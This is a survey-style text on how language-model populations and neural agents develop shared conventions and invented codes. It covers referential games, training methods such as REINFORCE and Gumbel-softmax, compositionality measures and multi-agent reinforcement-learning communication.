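*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language-model agents would settle on a shared convention. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs. Each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent's prompt included its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. The study tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024.

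Every population settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 populations did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won more often than others, even for models whose agents had no detectable favorite on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3 percent of the time. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, returned to M in 85 percent of cases, while those that had played Q and then M, also without a match, returned to Q in only 45 percent. Interaction magnified this difference because agents increasingly met others who played M. Testing single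 agents before they interact would not reveal such a bias.

The researchers also added a committed minority, agents that always played the losing letter, to populations that had already settled on a convention. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and which letter was established. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. An experiment with people by Damon Centola and others found a threshold of about 25 percent. The smallest and largest figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and had a different time limit. Still, a designer cannot assume that a convention is safe just because nearly every agent follows it.

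Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the experiment's rules made agreement trivial, since agents keep using a name that has just worked. They also argued that the models might recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that sticking to a successful name can slow agreement across a group, because different pairs start with different names. When they asked the models about the prompt, every response described a game against one opponent, whereas most research on naming games concerns populations. A memorized script would also not explain why a committed minority could reverse an established convention. This is a good answer to the claim that the models merely recite a known result, but training data could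 still affect how they respond to a success or a failure.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game on newer open-weight models. When all agents saw the names in the same order, they seemed to agree without negotiating, because they already preferred the same names. When each agent saw its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for every agent at every interaction, so a shared order cannot explain their results. Of all Bin Tareaf's results, only the formation of conventions held up well when he varied the set-up.

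Each population in the 2025 study consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's preferred name took over. It attributes this to larger models' stronger tendency to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory. No name is correct in these games, so the result does not show whether agents would give up a true answer as readily. But upgrading some of the agents in a group may change the conventions that all of them follow.

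## Training neural agents to invent a language in referential games

The urn learners in Lewis's game kept a separate urn for every state. That works for three sites but not for photographs, because a scout's camera almost never takes the same picture twice. A neural network can respond to a new picture much as it did to similar ones, so researchers use networks to study how agents might invent a code for realistic input. They usually train the networks on a referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver tries to pick it out from several candidates.

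### How to set up the game

1. Choose the objects. They may be photographs, colors or strings of letters. A vision network trained beforehand often turns each photograph into a list of numbers.
2. Choose the distractors. Each round has one target and one or more other objects. The designer decides how many distractors there are, how closely they resemble the target, and whether the sender sees them.
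3. Choose the vocabulary and the message length. With V symbols and messages of exactly L symbols, there are V^L possible messages.
4. Build the sender. This network turns the target into a probability for each symbol and draws one. For a longer message, it takes each symbol it has sent as a new input and draws the next, until it draws a stop symbol or reaches the limit.
5. Build the receiver. This network turns the message and each candidate into lists of numbers, and scores each candidate by how well its list matches the message's.
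6. Train both networks on whether the receiver picks the target, over many thousands of rounds.
7. Stop training and test the pair on new objects.

Nobody tells the agents what any symbol should mean. The number of candidates largely determines how much information a message must carry. With two candidates, a random guess is right half the time and a message needs only 1 bit, while with 128 candidates, a guess is right 0.8 percent of the time and a message needs at least 7 bits.

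### Getting a training signal through a symbol

Networks usually learn from gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and the training program computes it by working backward from the output through every layer. This requires each step between the weights and the error to be smooth, and sending a symbol is not. If a small change in the sender's weights raises the probability of a symbol from 0.40 to 0.41, the sender will almost always send the same symbol as before, leaving the error unchanged, but occasionally it will send a different one and the error will jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the sender can't learn from it. The receiver can, because its scores change smoothly with its own weights.

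Agents could exchange lists of real numbers instead of symbols, but this effectively joins the two agents into one large network, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. Two other methods let the agents keep using symbols.

REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, treats the message as an action. If t is the target, m the message and R the reward, the sender's weights change in proportion to

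(R − b) ∇ log p(m | t),

where p(m | t) is the probability that the sender gave to that message, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the sender's weights, and b is a baseline, usually a running average of past rewards. A message that does better than average becomes more likely for that target. Suppose the sender gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, sends A, and earns 1 when the average is 0.5. The update then pushes up the score from which the network computes A's probability, in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and pushes B's score down by the same amount.

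These steps follow the true gradient when averaged over many rounds. They require no information about the receiver except whether it succeeded, so the receiver could be a person or another company's program. However, individual steps are noisy, because one reward gives little information about which symbols in a message helped and none about the messages that the sender didn't try.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the symbol during training with a weighted mixture of all the symbols. The weight of symbol k is

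wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ),

where pₖ is the symbol's probability, gₖ = −log(−log uₖ), and uₖ is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly the mixture is spread. Suppose three symbols have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14, while at τ = 0.2 the second symbol has more than 0.99. The symbol with the largest weight is an exact random draw from the original probabilities, yet the weights themselves change smoothly, so a gradient can pass back from the receiver into the sender.

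However, a mixture can carry far more information than a symbol, and a receiver trained on mixtures may do badly with symbols. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) found that success fell by up to 20 percent when symbols replaced mixtures. They therefore used a "straight-through" version, which sends only the symbol with the largest weight but computes the gradient as if the sender had sent the mixture. That gradient is biased, but they estimated that after 400 updates it pointed in roughly the right direction more than 99 percent of the time. The method also needs access to the receiver's internals during training.

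In Havrylov and Titov's game, REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method, and it did better only when messages were one symbol long. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found a similar gap in a number-guessing game, where more than half of training runs succeeded with Gumbel-softmax but only about 20 percent did with REINFORCE. A hybrid that trains the receiver with ordinary gradients and only the sender with a REINFORCE-like rule also succeeded more than half the time. REINFORCE on its own therefore makes most sense when a designer cannot compute gradients for the receiver.

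### Two early successes

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained two agents with REINFORCE on photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw the same two pictures, and the sender, which was told which one was the target, sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After training, the agents succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of test games. One sender design used up to 58 symbols, but the other used only two, which corresponded loosely to living and non-living things.

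Lazaridou and colleagues then showed the agents different pictures of the same two kinds of object, to encourage words for kinds. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The success rate stayed between 92 and 100 percent, and the symbols matched human categories slightly better.

Havrylov and Titov made the game harder by having the receiver choose among 128 photographs while the sender saw only the target. The sender could use up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. A pair of agents trained on half of the available training images picked the target 95.65 percent of the time. Longer messages shortened training with the straight-through method, even though they greatly increased the number of possible codes.

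### Agents that succeed on pure noise

A success rate near 100 percent does not prove that the agents have words for what the pictures show. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both of Lazaridou and colleagues' games, then gave the trained agents pairs of random noise images, which contain no objects to name, instead of photographs. Agents trained on identical pictures still succeeded 95 percent of the time, and those trained on different pictures 87 percent, where guessing would give 50.

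Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared which pictures the networks treated as similar. After the sender and receiver had been trained successfully on the same pictures, the sender's similarities correlated at 0.98 with the receiver's but at only 0.33 with those of the vision network that supplied the input. Two pictures of avocados had become dissimilar to the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly identical. When the target and distractor were swapped in pairs of noise images, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 percent of the time. A symbol therefore seems to have meant something like "the picture with more of this low-level feature" rather than naming an object such as an avocado.

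Showing the two agents different pictures was supposed to prevent this, but it only reduced the problem. Another possible remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by cropping them. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021) reports that models trained without it failed the noise test. In a larger game in the same paper, however, one of Lazaridou and colleagues' senders fell to chance on noise, and so passed, even without augmentation. The reason remains unclear. Augmentation hardly affected that sender's success in the game, so a designer needs to run the noise test as well as measure accuracy.

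### No more information than the task needs

A comparison that carries 1 bit is enough to tell two pictures apart. Kharitonov and colleagues showed that agents tend to send close to the minimum information a task requires. Their sender saw an eight-bit number and could send one of 1,024 symbols. The receiver already saw some of the bits and had to produce the whole number. When the receiver lacked three bits, successful pairs settled on messages with an entropy close to 3 bits, even though the sender could have sent all eight.

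The same happened with images of handwritten two-digit numbers from 00 to 99, which the researchers had grouped into between 2 and 100 classes. The messages carried little information beyond the class. The researchers measured this by feeding every input to the trained sender, computing the entropy of its messages and comparing it with the minimum entropy the task requires.

In one apparent exception, the sender's messages still carried information even though the receiver could already see all eight bits. When Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages among the inputs, performance did not change. The receiver had therefore been ignoring the messages, so nothing pushed the sender toward a simpler code.

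A designer who wants richer messages has to make the task require them, for instance by hiding more information from the receiver or adding classes. Raising the Gumbel-softmax temperature also leads to messages with more information than necessary, but Kharitonov and colleagues found that a less discrete channel made the networks more prone to overfitting and easier to mislead with adversarial inputs. The tendency to send only as much information as the task requires may also be weaker than their results suggest. Across the many languages in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), success correlated with entropy (0.57), but the agents did not strictly minimize entropy.

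### Long messages for common meanings

Agents that send little information can still send very long messages. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested for this pattern with 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13 percent of the time, and the rarest came up a thousandth as often. The receiver had to name the input without a list of candidates.

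Agent pairs with more than 99 percent accuracy gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, whereas people give them the shortest. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, the average message length, weighted by input frequency, was 29.40. The same average is 3.68 for common English words and would be 2.29 for the best possible code. The agents' average was also significantly higher than the averages from 100,000 random reassignments of their messages to inputs.

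Chaabouni and colleagues traced the preference for long messages to the receiver. Untrained senders did not show this preference, but even untrained receivers produced more distinct internal states for the long messages of trained senders than for shorter codes, which makes the long messages easier to tell apart. Because the sender was not penalized for using more symbols, there was no pressure to shorten messages.

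The researchers corrected this by adding α × (message length) to the error that the sender is trained to reduce. With α = 0.5, the average fell to 7.22 and frequent inputs got shorter messages, though fewer training runs succeeded. If α was too large, the agents never learned to communicate. *LazImpa* (2020) combined a length penalty with a receiver trained to guess before the message ends, which lowered the frequency-weighted average to 3.78. Even in these shorter messages, the receiver relied on only about 60 percent of the symbols.

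### Frozen language models that adapt through their prompts

All these agents learn by changing their weights. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) keeps the weights fixed and changes only the instructions. The sender is GLM-5 and the receiver is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After a batch of rounds, a third model reads one agent's messages or choices and their scores, then proposes new instructions for that agent. An optimizer keeps them if they score better. Each agent has its own optimizer, which has no access to the other agent's side of the game.

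In the easier game, an object is a string of four letters from a set of eight, and a message is 12 binary symbols, which leaves exactly three for each letter. After 1,200 rounds, the pair identified 90.6 percent of objects it had never seen, choosing among eight candidates. Guessing would give 12.5 percent, but Anand and colleagues use a stricter baseline of 58.9 percent, because a receiver that doesn't know the code can still notice when two blocks of a message match and rule out candidates without a repeated letter in the same places.

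The pair reached 90.6 percent with its memory of past rounds switched off, so the code was in the instructions, where a person can read it, which is a clear advantage over a code hidden in weights. However, one model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote both agents' instructions, so its tendencies may have helped them settle on the same code. Those tendencies were not enough by themselves, since a pair optimized without any memory of past rounds got only 45.1 percent.

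In the harder game, each object is three letters from a set of six, and each message is eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter separately would take three symbols per letter, or nine in all, so the agents have to encode the object as a whole. One solution is to treat the letters as the digits of a base-six number and write that number in binary. For example, the digits 3, 5 and 4 give 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110.

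The original method succeeded only 11.2 percent of the time here, compared with 5 percent for guessing among the 20 candidates. The receiver succeeded 96.8 percent of the time when the researchers gave it the rule, so it could apply the rule, but it rarely saw enough successful rounds to work the rule out. The researchers then penalized the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer, and optimized the sender first. The sender settled on a usable rule in four of seven attempts. With a settled sender, the receiver learned the whole rule in one of ten runs when Opus 4.8 rewrote its instructions, and in four of four when GPT-5.6 Sol did. The runs were few and mainly used one pair of models, but they suggest that the choice of model to write the prompts matters at least as much as the game.

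### Evidence about human language

Researchers who see these games as evidence about human language point out that they can remove one pressure and observe the effect, which nobody can do with the history of English. Chaabouni and colleagues argue from their results that short words for common things depend on a balance between the speaker's effort and the listener's need to tell words apart. They cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer words when these took no extra effort. Kharitonov and colleagues compare their agents' minimal codes with kinship terms. Most languages distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother.

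Lazaridou and Baroni describe work by Laura Graesser and others in which two agents with different codes came to share one once a third agent joined. When two communities of similar size met, they developed a mixed code simpler than either original one, much like a pidgin.

However, similar statistics can have different causes. Random typing also produces short frequent words, because there are few short strings and they tend to go to the most common meanings. The resemblance is also often partial. The 2025 search for human-like languages found that symbol frequencies in its best codes dropped off abruptly, whereas human languages have a long tail of rare words. Agents that name noise as readily as real objects are also a poor model of how people learn nouns.

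Agents that start with a human language can still change what its words mean as they play. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) taught networks English color names from about 12,400 human examples and then had them play a game with three colors. Playing with the distractors in view raised the average number of color words they used from 12.7 to 34.5, closer to the 49 in the human data, and the agents chose more specific words when the colors were alike. But the typical color for each word ended up more than twice as far from the human one as before, and one agent began to call an olive shade "purple".

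Language models are even weaker evidence about how a language could start from nothing, because they have already learned from human text, including how to count in binary. Referential games can show that a pressure is enough to produce a feature of language in some kind of learner. Testing whether the same pressure produced that feature in people requires an experiment with people, and one such experiment on word length had results consistent with those from the games.

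## Getting an invented language to combine parts into new meanings

The frozen language models that used three binary symbols for each letter could name strings they had never seen, because the receiver could decode one letter at a time. If they had used an arbitrary message for every string, they could not have named a new one. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. English is compositional, so someone who knows "red box" and "blue tube" can understand "blue box" on first hearing it.

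Invented codes often have some structure without being compositional in this sense. Lazaridou and Baroni report that in Havrylov and Titov's photograph game, the message for a pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first symbol meant food, the second baked food and the third pizza. These symbols narrow a category step by step instead of naming separate properties, such as color and shape, that could combine in new ways.

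### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose the scout describes parcels that are red (0) or blue (1), and boxes (0) or tubes (1). It could use any of these codes:

| Parcel | Ordered code | Scrambled code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (red box) | aa | aa | ac |
| 01 (red tube) | ab | bb | da |
| 10 (blue box) | ba | ba | bc |
| 11 (blue tube) | bb | ab | db |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
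| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Topographic similarity is the correlation between the distances among meanings and the distances among the messages that express them. The distance between two parcels is the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between two messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. For the pairs 00–01, 00–10, 00–11, 01–10, 01–11 and 10–11, the parcel distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. The ordered code's message distances match these for every pair, so it scores 1. The scrambled code's message distances are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2. The parcel distances and the scrambled code's distances both average 4/3, the products of their deviations from that average sum to −2/3, and each list's squared deviations sum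 to 4/3, so the correlation is −0.5.

That score makes the scrambled code look worse than random, even though its second symbol always gives the parcel's shape. The free-order code is completely regular, with a and b for color and c and d for shape, but it scores only 0.5 because the same symbols in a different order count as a different message.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed two measures that look for specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement asks whether each position in the message is about one attribute only. For the symbol sⱼ in position j, let a₁ be the attribute with which it has the most mutual information and a₂ the runner-up. With messages of length L, the score is

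(1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the scrambled code, the second position scores 1 and the first scores 0, because on its own the first symbol carries no information about either attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement replaces each position with a count of how often a given symbol occurs in the message, so order doesn't matter. The ordered code scores 0 on this measure, since "ab" and "ba" contain the same symbols.

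The measures disagree on codes that agents learned, as well as on toy examples. Across all the learned codes in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, topographic similarity correlated at only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols measure. A designer should decide which kind of structure is useful before choosing a score.

### Limiting the vocabulary, the memory and the channel

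Researchers have tried several ways to push agents toward compositional codes, and the most obvious is to give them too few symbols for any other kind of code. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave one agent an object with a color, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. A second agent had to find out two of these attributes, such as color and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents learned to answer perfectly on the training objects, and the researchers then tested them on new ones.

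| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Does the answering agent remember the first round? | Both attributes right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols for 64 objects, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Twelve answer symbols were enough to give each attribute value its own symbol, but the agents used the two answers together as a single label, so a symbol's meaning depended on the round. An agent without memory could not tell the rounds apart, so its symbols had to mean the same thing in both, and a compositional code emerged.

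The last step changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The test was also small, using about 13 of the 64 objects.

A channel with too little bandwidth can also rule out a compositional code, as it did in the frozen models' harder game. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, point out that such a code needs more bandwidth but less memory. With five shapes and five colors, it takes 6 bits instead of 5, but the agents store only 10 entries instead of 25.

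One experiment used six attributes with ten values each. The million possible combinations fit into 20 bits, but a compositional code needs 4 bits per attribute, or 24 in total. The agents reached perfect compositionality only when they had at least 24 bits. Larger networks could manage with fewer bits by using less regular codes.

Resnick and colleagues also expected networks above a certain size to memorize their examples instead of learning a regular code. One network with 971,400 weights got every training example right and every validation example wrong, but such cases were rare. Tests of networks with up to about 1.5 million weights did not reveal such a size limit. A designer therefore has little reason to shrink a network to make its code more compositional.

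### Teaching new listeners

A code may also become more regular if new agents have to keep learning it. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) first compared a hand-made compositional code for 32 colored shapes with versions that assigned the same messages to the shapes at random. New receivers learned the compositional code much faster. This makes sense because every message about a red object helps a receiver learn the symbol for red.

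They then trained a sender for 300,000 steps and replaced its receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 steps. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59, but fell to 0.51 when the sender kept the same receiver. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs, so the difference is reliable, but it is small, and the codes remained far from fully regular. Communication succeeded about 97 percent of the time in both cases.

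Topographic similarity stayed around 0.56 when ten receivers were replaced in turn, so that they were at different stages of learning, but it rose to 0.59 when all ten were replaced at once. Li and Bowling suggest that the abrupt change makes the sender choose symbols more randomly for a while, which gives it a chance to abandon an irregular code.

### Iterated learning

Iterated learning also replaces the sender. Each generation learns the code from the previous generation's output and then produces the examples for the next one. If a learner sees only some of the messages, it has to guess the rest, so irregular messages tend to disappear while regular patterns survive. This limit on what passes between generations is called the transmission bottleneck.

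The easiest code to learn uses a single message for everything, so ease of learning alone can produce a useless language. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, describe the usual argument that agents also need to tell meanings apart. Without that need, codes become ambiguous, and without the bottleneck that favors easily learned codes, messages can stay arbitrary. A compositional code is easy to learn and still distinguishes meanings.

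In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith had people learn an artificial language from the output of earlier participants. Chaabouni and colleagues cite many similar human experiments and simulations in which languages became more compositional as they passed to new learners. Yi Ren and colleagues applied the method to neural agents in 2020 by resetting the networks between generations and training the new networks on messages from the old ones.

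The gains can be slight when neural agents describe images. Elberg and colleagues used pictures of colored three-dimensional shapes and of a robot arm, and had the receiver reconstruct each picture. Having each new sender copy the old sender's messages raised topographic similarity from 0.244 to 0.257 on the shapes and from 0.133 to 0.135 on the robot arm. Their method instead lets the new sender use any message that leads the old receiver to produce the same picture. This raised the scores to 0.283 and 0.156, perhaps because the new sender could move further from the old code.

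On the shapes, the score reached 0.292 when training also rewarded the receiver for good reconstructions partway through a message and the sender for making its messages differ. These extra rewards did not help further on the robot arm. The scores are not comparable with Li and Bowling's, because the objects and distance measures differ, but none comes close to the score of a fully compositional code.

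### Noise and redundancy

Łukasz Kuciński and colleagues proposed in 2021 that noise in the channel could help compositional codes emerge. The scout's codes show one way this could work. If noise changes one symbol of the ordered code from a to b or back, the carrier gets exactly one attribute wrong. In the scrambled code, changing the second symbol turns a red box into a blue tube, which gets both attributes wrong, and the average over all such errors is 1.5 wrong attributes. This gives the ordered code an advantage only if the agents are rewarded for each correct attribute. If the reward requires every attribute to be right, the two codes do equally badly.

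Noise can also lead agents to build redundancy into their messages. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), a sender used messages of ten symbols, from a vocabulary of 20, to tell a receiver which photograph to pick. The channel randomly replaced some symbols with a marker for "unknown", and the sender never learned which ones. The redundancy that the agents developed often let the receiver pick the right photograph from a partial message. The researchers call this implicit repair because the sender prevents misunderstandings instead of answering requests for clarification. The codes also worked at other noise levels and without noise.

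A sender can repeat an arbitrary label as easily as a regular one, so a redundant language need not be compositional. It is also unclear whether training with noise helps agents generalize to new images. Vital and colleagues say in one place that agents trained with noise generalize as well as those trained without it, and in another that they generalize better.

### Do compositional codes generalize better?

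Much of the interest in compositionality comes from the assumption that agents need it to describe new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this assumption with objects that had two to four attributes and 4 to 100 values per attribute. The receiver had to name every value, and the researchers held back 10 percent of the combinations for testing.

Agents' accuracy on new combinations depended heavily on the variety of the training objects. With two attributes of ten values each, agents got none of the new combinations right. With 100 values each, they got 92.7 percent right. Accuracy also depended on seeing each value in a large share of its possible combinations, not just on the number of examples. When the researchers kept the number of objects at 10,000 but raised the number of values per attribute, accuracy fell to 66.7 percent with 140 values and 22.8 percent with 200. Kottur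 and colleagues' world of 64 objects may therefore have been too small for their agents to generalize without special restrictions.

Compositionality seemed to matter much less. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. This evidence is limited because most settings had at most ten runs, and with so few, a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the researchers' threshold. Their individual examples are more convincing. In one setting, codes with over 98 percent accuracy on new combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

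One of these codes, which used three symbols for two attributes, shows how agents can generalize without perfect compositionality. The receiver could identify the first attribute from the third symbol alone 89 percent of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol alone 68 percent of the time. The first symbol resolved the ambiguous cases for both, much as context tells an English speaker which meaning of "bank" applies.

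Codes with high positional scores do seem to generalize well, though. Of the codes with a positional score above 0.5, 90 percent were more than 80 percent accurate on new combinations. For topographic similarity, the figure was only 11 percent. These percentages combine large and small worlds, so they don't isolate the effect of structure, but they give reason not to treat high topographic similarity as a sign of good generalization.

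Compositional codes were also easier for new receivers to learn. The researchers froze senders whose codes already generalized well and trained new receivers to understand them. In the main setting, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with the new receiver's accuracy on unseen combinations. For receivers with a different architecture, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50. The correlations mostly disappeared when messages were 12 symbols long.

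Kharitonov and Baroni took a stronger position in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020). According to Chaabouni and colleagues, that work used hand-crafted simulations. The two results are compatible if the 2020 paper's claim is only that an irregular code *can* be easy to learn. Among the codes that agents actually developed, the more regular ones were usually easier to learn.

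### Learning the parts before combining them

Most of these pressures leave the agents to discover the parts of their code while they are solving the whole task. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, instead train them in two steps:

1. The sender sees several targets that share exactly one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It learns a codebook, a fixed set of internal vectors that serve as words, and has to find one for what the targets have in common.
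2. The sender describes targets that share several properties, using words from the same codebook.

On a synthetic dataset with five attributes, the agents identified targets from new combinations 100 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when they skipped the first step. They did just as well without any training on combinations. On images of colored shapes, accuracy was 99 percent with the first step and 26 percent without it. Results were weaker on photographs of real scenes. The sender needs at least two targets in the first step, because a single blue circle gives it no reason to separate "blue" from "circle". With one target, compositionality fell almost to chance.

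The synthetic dataset also shows why the choice of measure matters. The code's messages were collections of words in no fixed order, so it scored 0.98 on the bag-of-symbols measure but 0.05 on the positional one. Someone using only the positional measure would have called a nearly perfect code a failure.

These gains are much larger than those from new listeners or iterated learning, but they depend more on the designer, who has to know which properties exist and group the training examples accordingly. Carmeli and colleagues also matched the number of words to the number of properties and the length of messages to the length of the descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn and recombine parts that a designer has picked out, but not that they will find those parts themselves.

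It also contains new evidence that agents can generalize without compositionality. When the researchers encoded the objects as QR codes, whose visible parts do not correspond to properties, agents that skipped the first step identified 98 percent of targets from new combinations. Their positional and bag-of-symbols scores were almost zero. Adding the first step lowered accuracy to 95 percent.

### Choosing a pressure for the job

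If the same two agents will always work together and only need to handle new combinations, a designer should start by training them on more varied objects. Testing them on combinations held back from training will show whether this is enough, and a compositionality score adds little to that test.

The case for compositionality is stronger when the receivers will change, for example because another company will build them. Replacing all the receivers at intervals during training is then a sensible way to encourage it. The designer can also freeze the sender and measure directly how long untrained receivers take to learn the code, preferably using the architectures that will be used in practice.

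If a channel loses symbols, training should include losses at a realistic rate. Rewarding agents for each attribute separately encourages messages that still convey some attributes when one symbol is lost. A regular code can also help. In one of Chaabouni and colleagues' more compositional codes, both attributes were still right 61 percent of the time after the least informative symbol was scrambled. In an irregular code that was equally accurate without scrambling, both were right at most 8 percent of the time after any one symbol was scrambled.

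If people need to read the messages and the designer can list the relevant properties, teaching those properties first is the most promising method so far. This method is less useful when nobody knows what the parts should be. Iterated learning doesn't require such a list, but the designer should expect a modest improvement and check what individual symbols mean.

None of these methods requires the smallest possible channel. In Chaabouni and colleagues' larger worlds, the smallest channels that let agents learn successfully had, on average, 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were objects. Larger channels did not harm generalization.

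## Teaching agents to pass messages for a joint task

In a referential game, agents only have to communicate. Delivery robots and self-driving cars also have to move, and a message helps them only if it leads to better movements. Researchers usually study this problem with a team of agents that share one reward. At each step, every agent observes part of the situation, takes an action and sends a message, which the others can read before they next act. The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The messages are cheap talk between agents with common interests, but the agents still have to learn a code.

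### Why learning to talk is hard

Suppose a car starts sending "1" whenever it is about to enter a junction. If the other cars do not yet brake when they receive "1", the message achieves nothing. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) points out that this discourages the sender from using the message again, however useful the code would have been. The other cars have no reason to respond to "1" until it reliably means something. Sending "1" and braking in response have to develop together, which rarely happens by chance.

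The agents also keep changing as they learn. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent can treat its teammates as part of a fixed environment only while they are not learning. When they all learn at once, what an agent learned about the message "1" a thousand rounds ago may no longer be true. Foerster and colleagues therefore turned off experience replay, a common technique in which an agent keeps learning from stored experience.

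One of their test problems is the switch riddle. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch's position and may change it. He may also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room, which gives the team a reward of 1 if true and −1 if false. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch, which carries one bit. With three prisoners, the game lasts at most six days. If the prisoners ignored the switch and always made the announcement on the last day, they would be right 74 percent of the time and average a reward of 0.48.

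The prisoners can do better if one position means that one prisoner has visited so far and the other means that two have. A prisoner who finds the "two" position on his first visit knows that he is the third, so he can safely make the announcement. People can work this out, but an agent learning by trial and error has a vast number of alternatives to search. With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies.

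### Passing messages or passing gradients

Foerster and colleagues compared two methods. Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more action. The agent estimates the future reward, Q, for each message it could send, and usually sends the one with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate for the message it sent toward

r + γ max Q(next step),

where r is the reward it just received and γ is the weight on future rewards. The receiver gives the sender no other feedback.

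Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training, so that a gradient can pass from the receiver back to the sender. The sender produces a real number m, and the receiver gets

1 / (1 + e^−(m + noise)).

After training, the receiver gets 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise prepares the agents for this change. If the noise is −2, an m of 0.5 arrives as 0.18 instead of 0.62, but an m of 6 still arrives as 0.98. The sender therefore learns to use extreme values, so the received signal changes little when it is converted to a single bit. Like the relaxed symbols in referential games, DIAL needs access to the receiver's network during training.

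A small game shows why the gradient helps. Two agents each see a random bit, the first sends a one-bit message, and the second chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the two bits and the choice add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Until the second agent responds to messages in a useful way, both messages earn 0 on average, so RIAL gives the first agent no reason to prefer either. The DIAL gradient depends on what the second agent saw and did, so it can show how a different message would have affected the result even when the average reward is zero.

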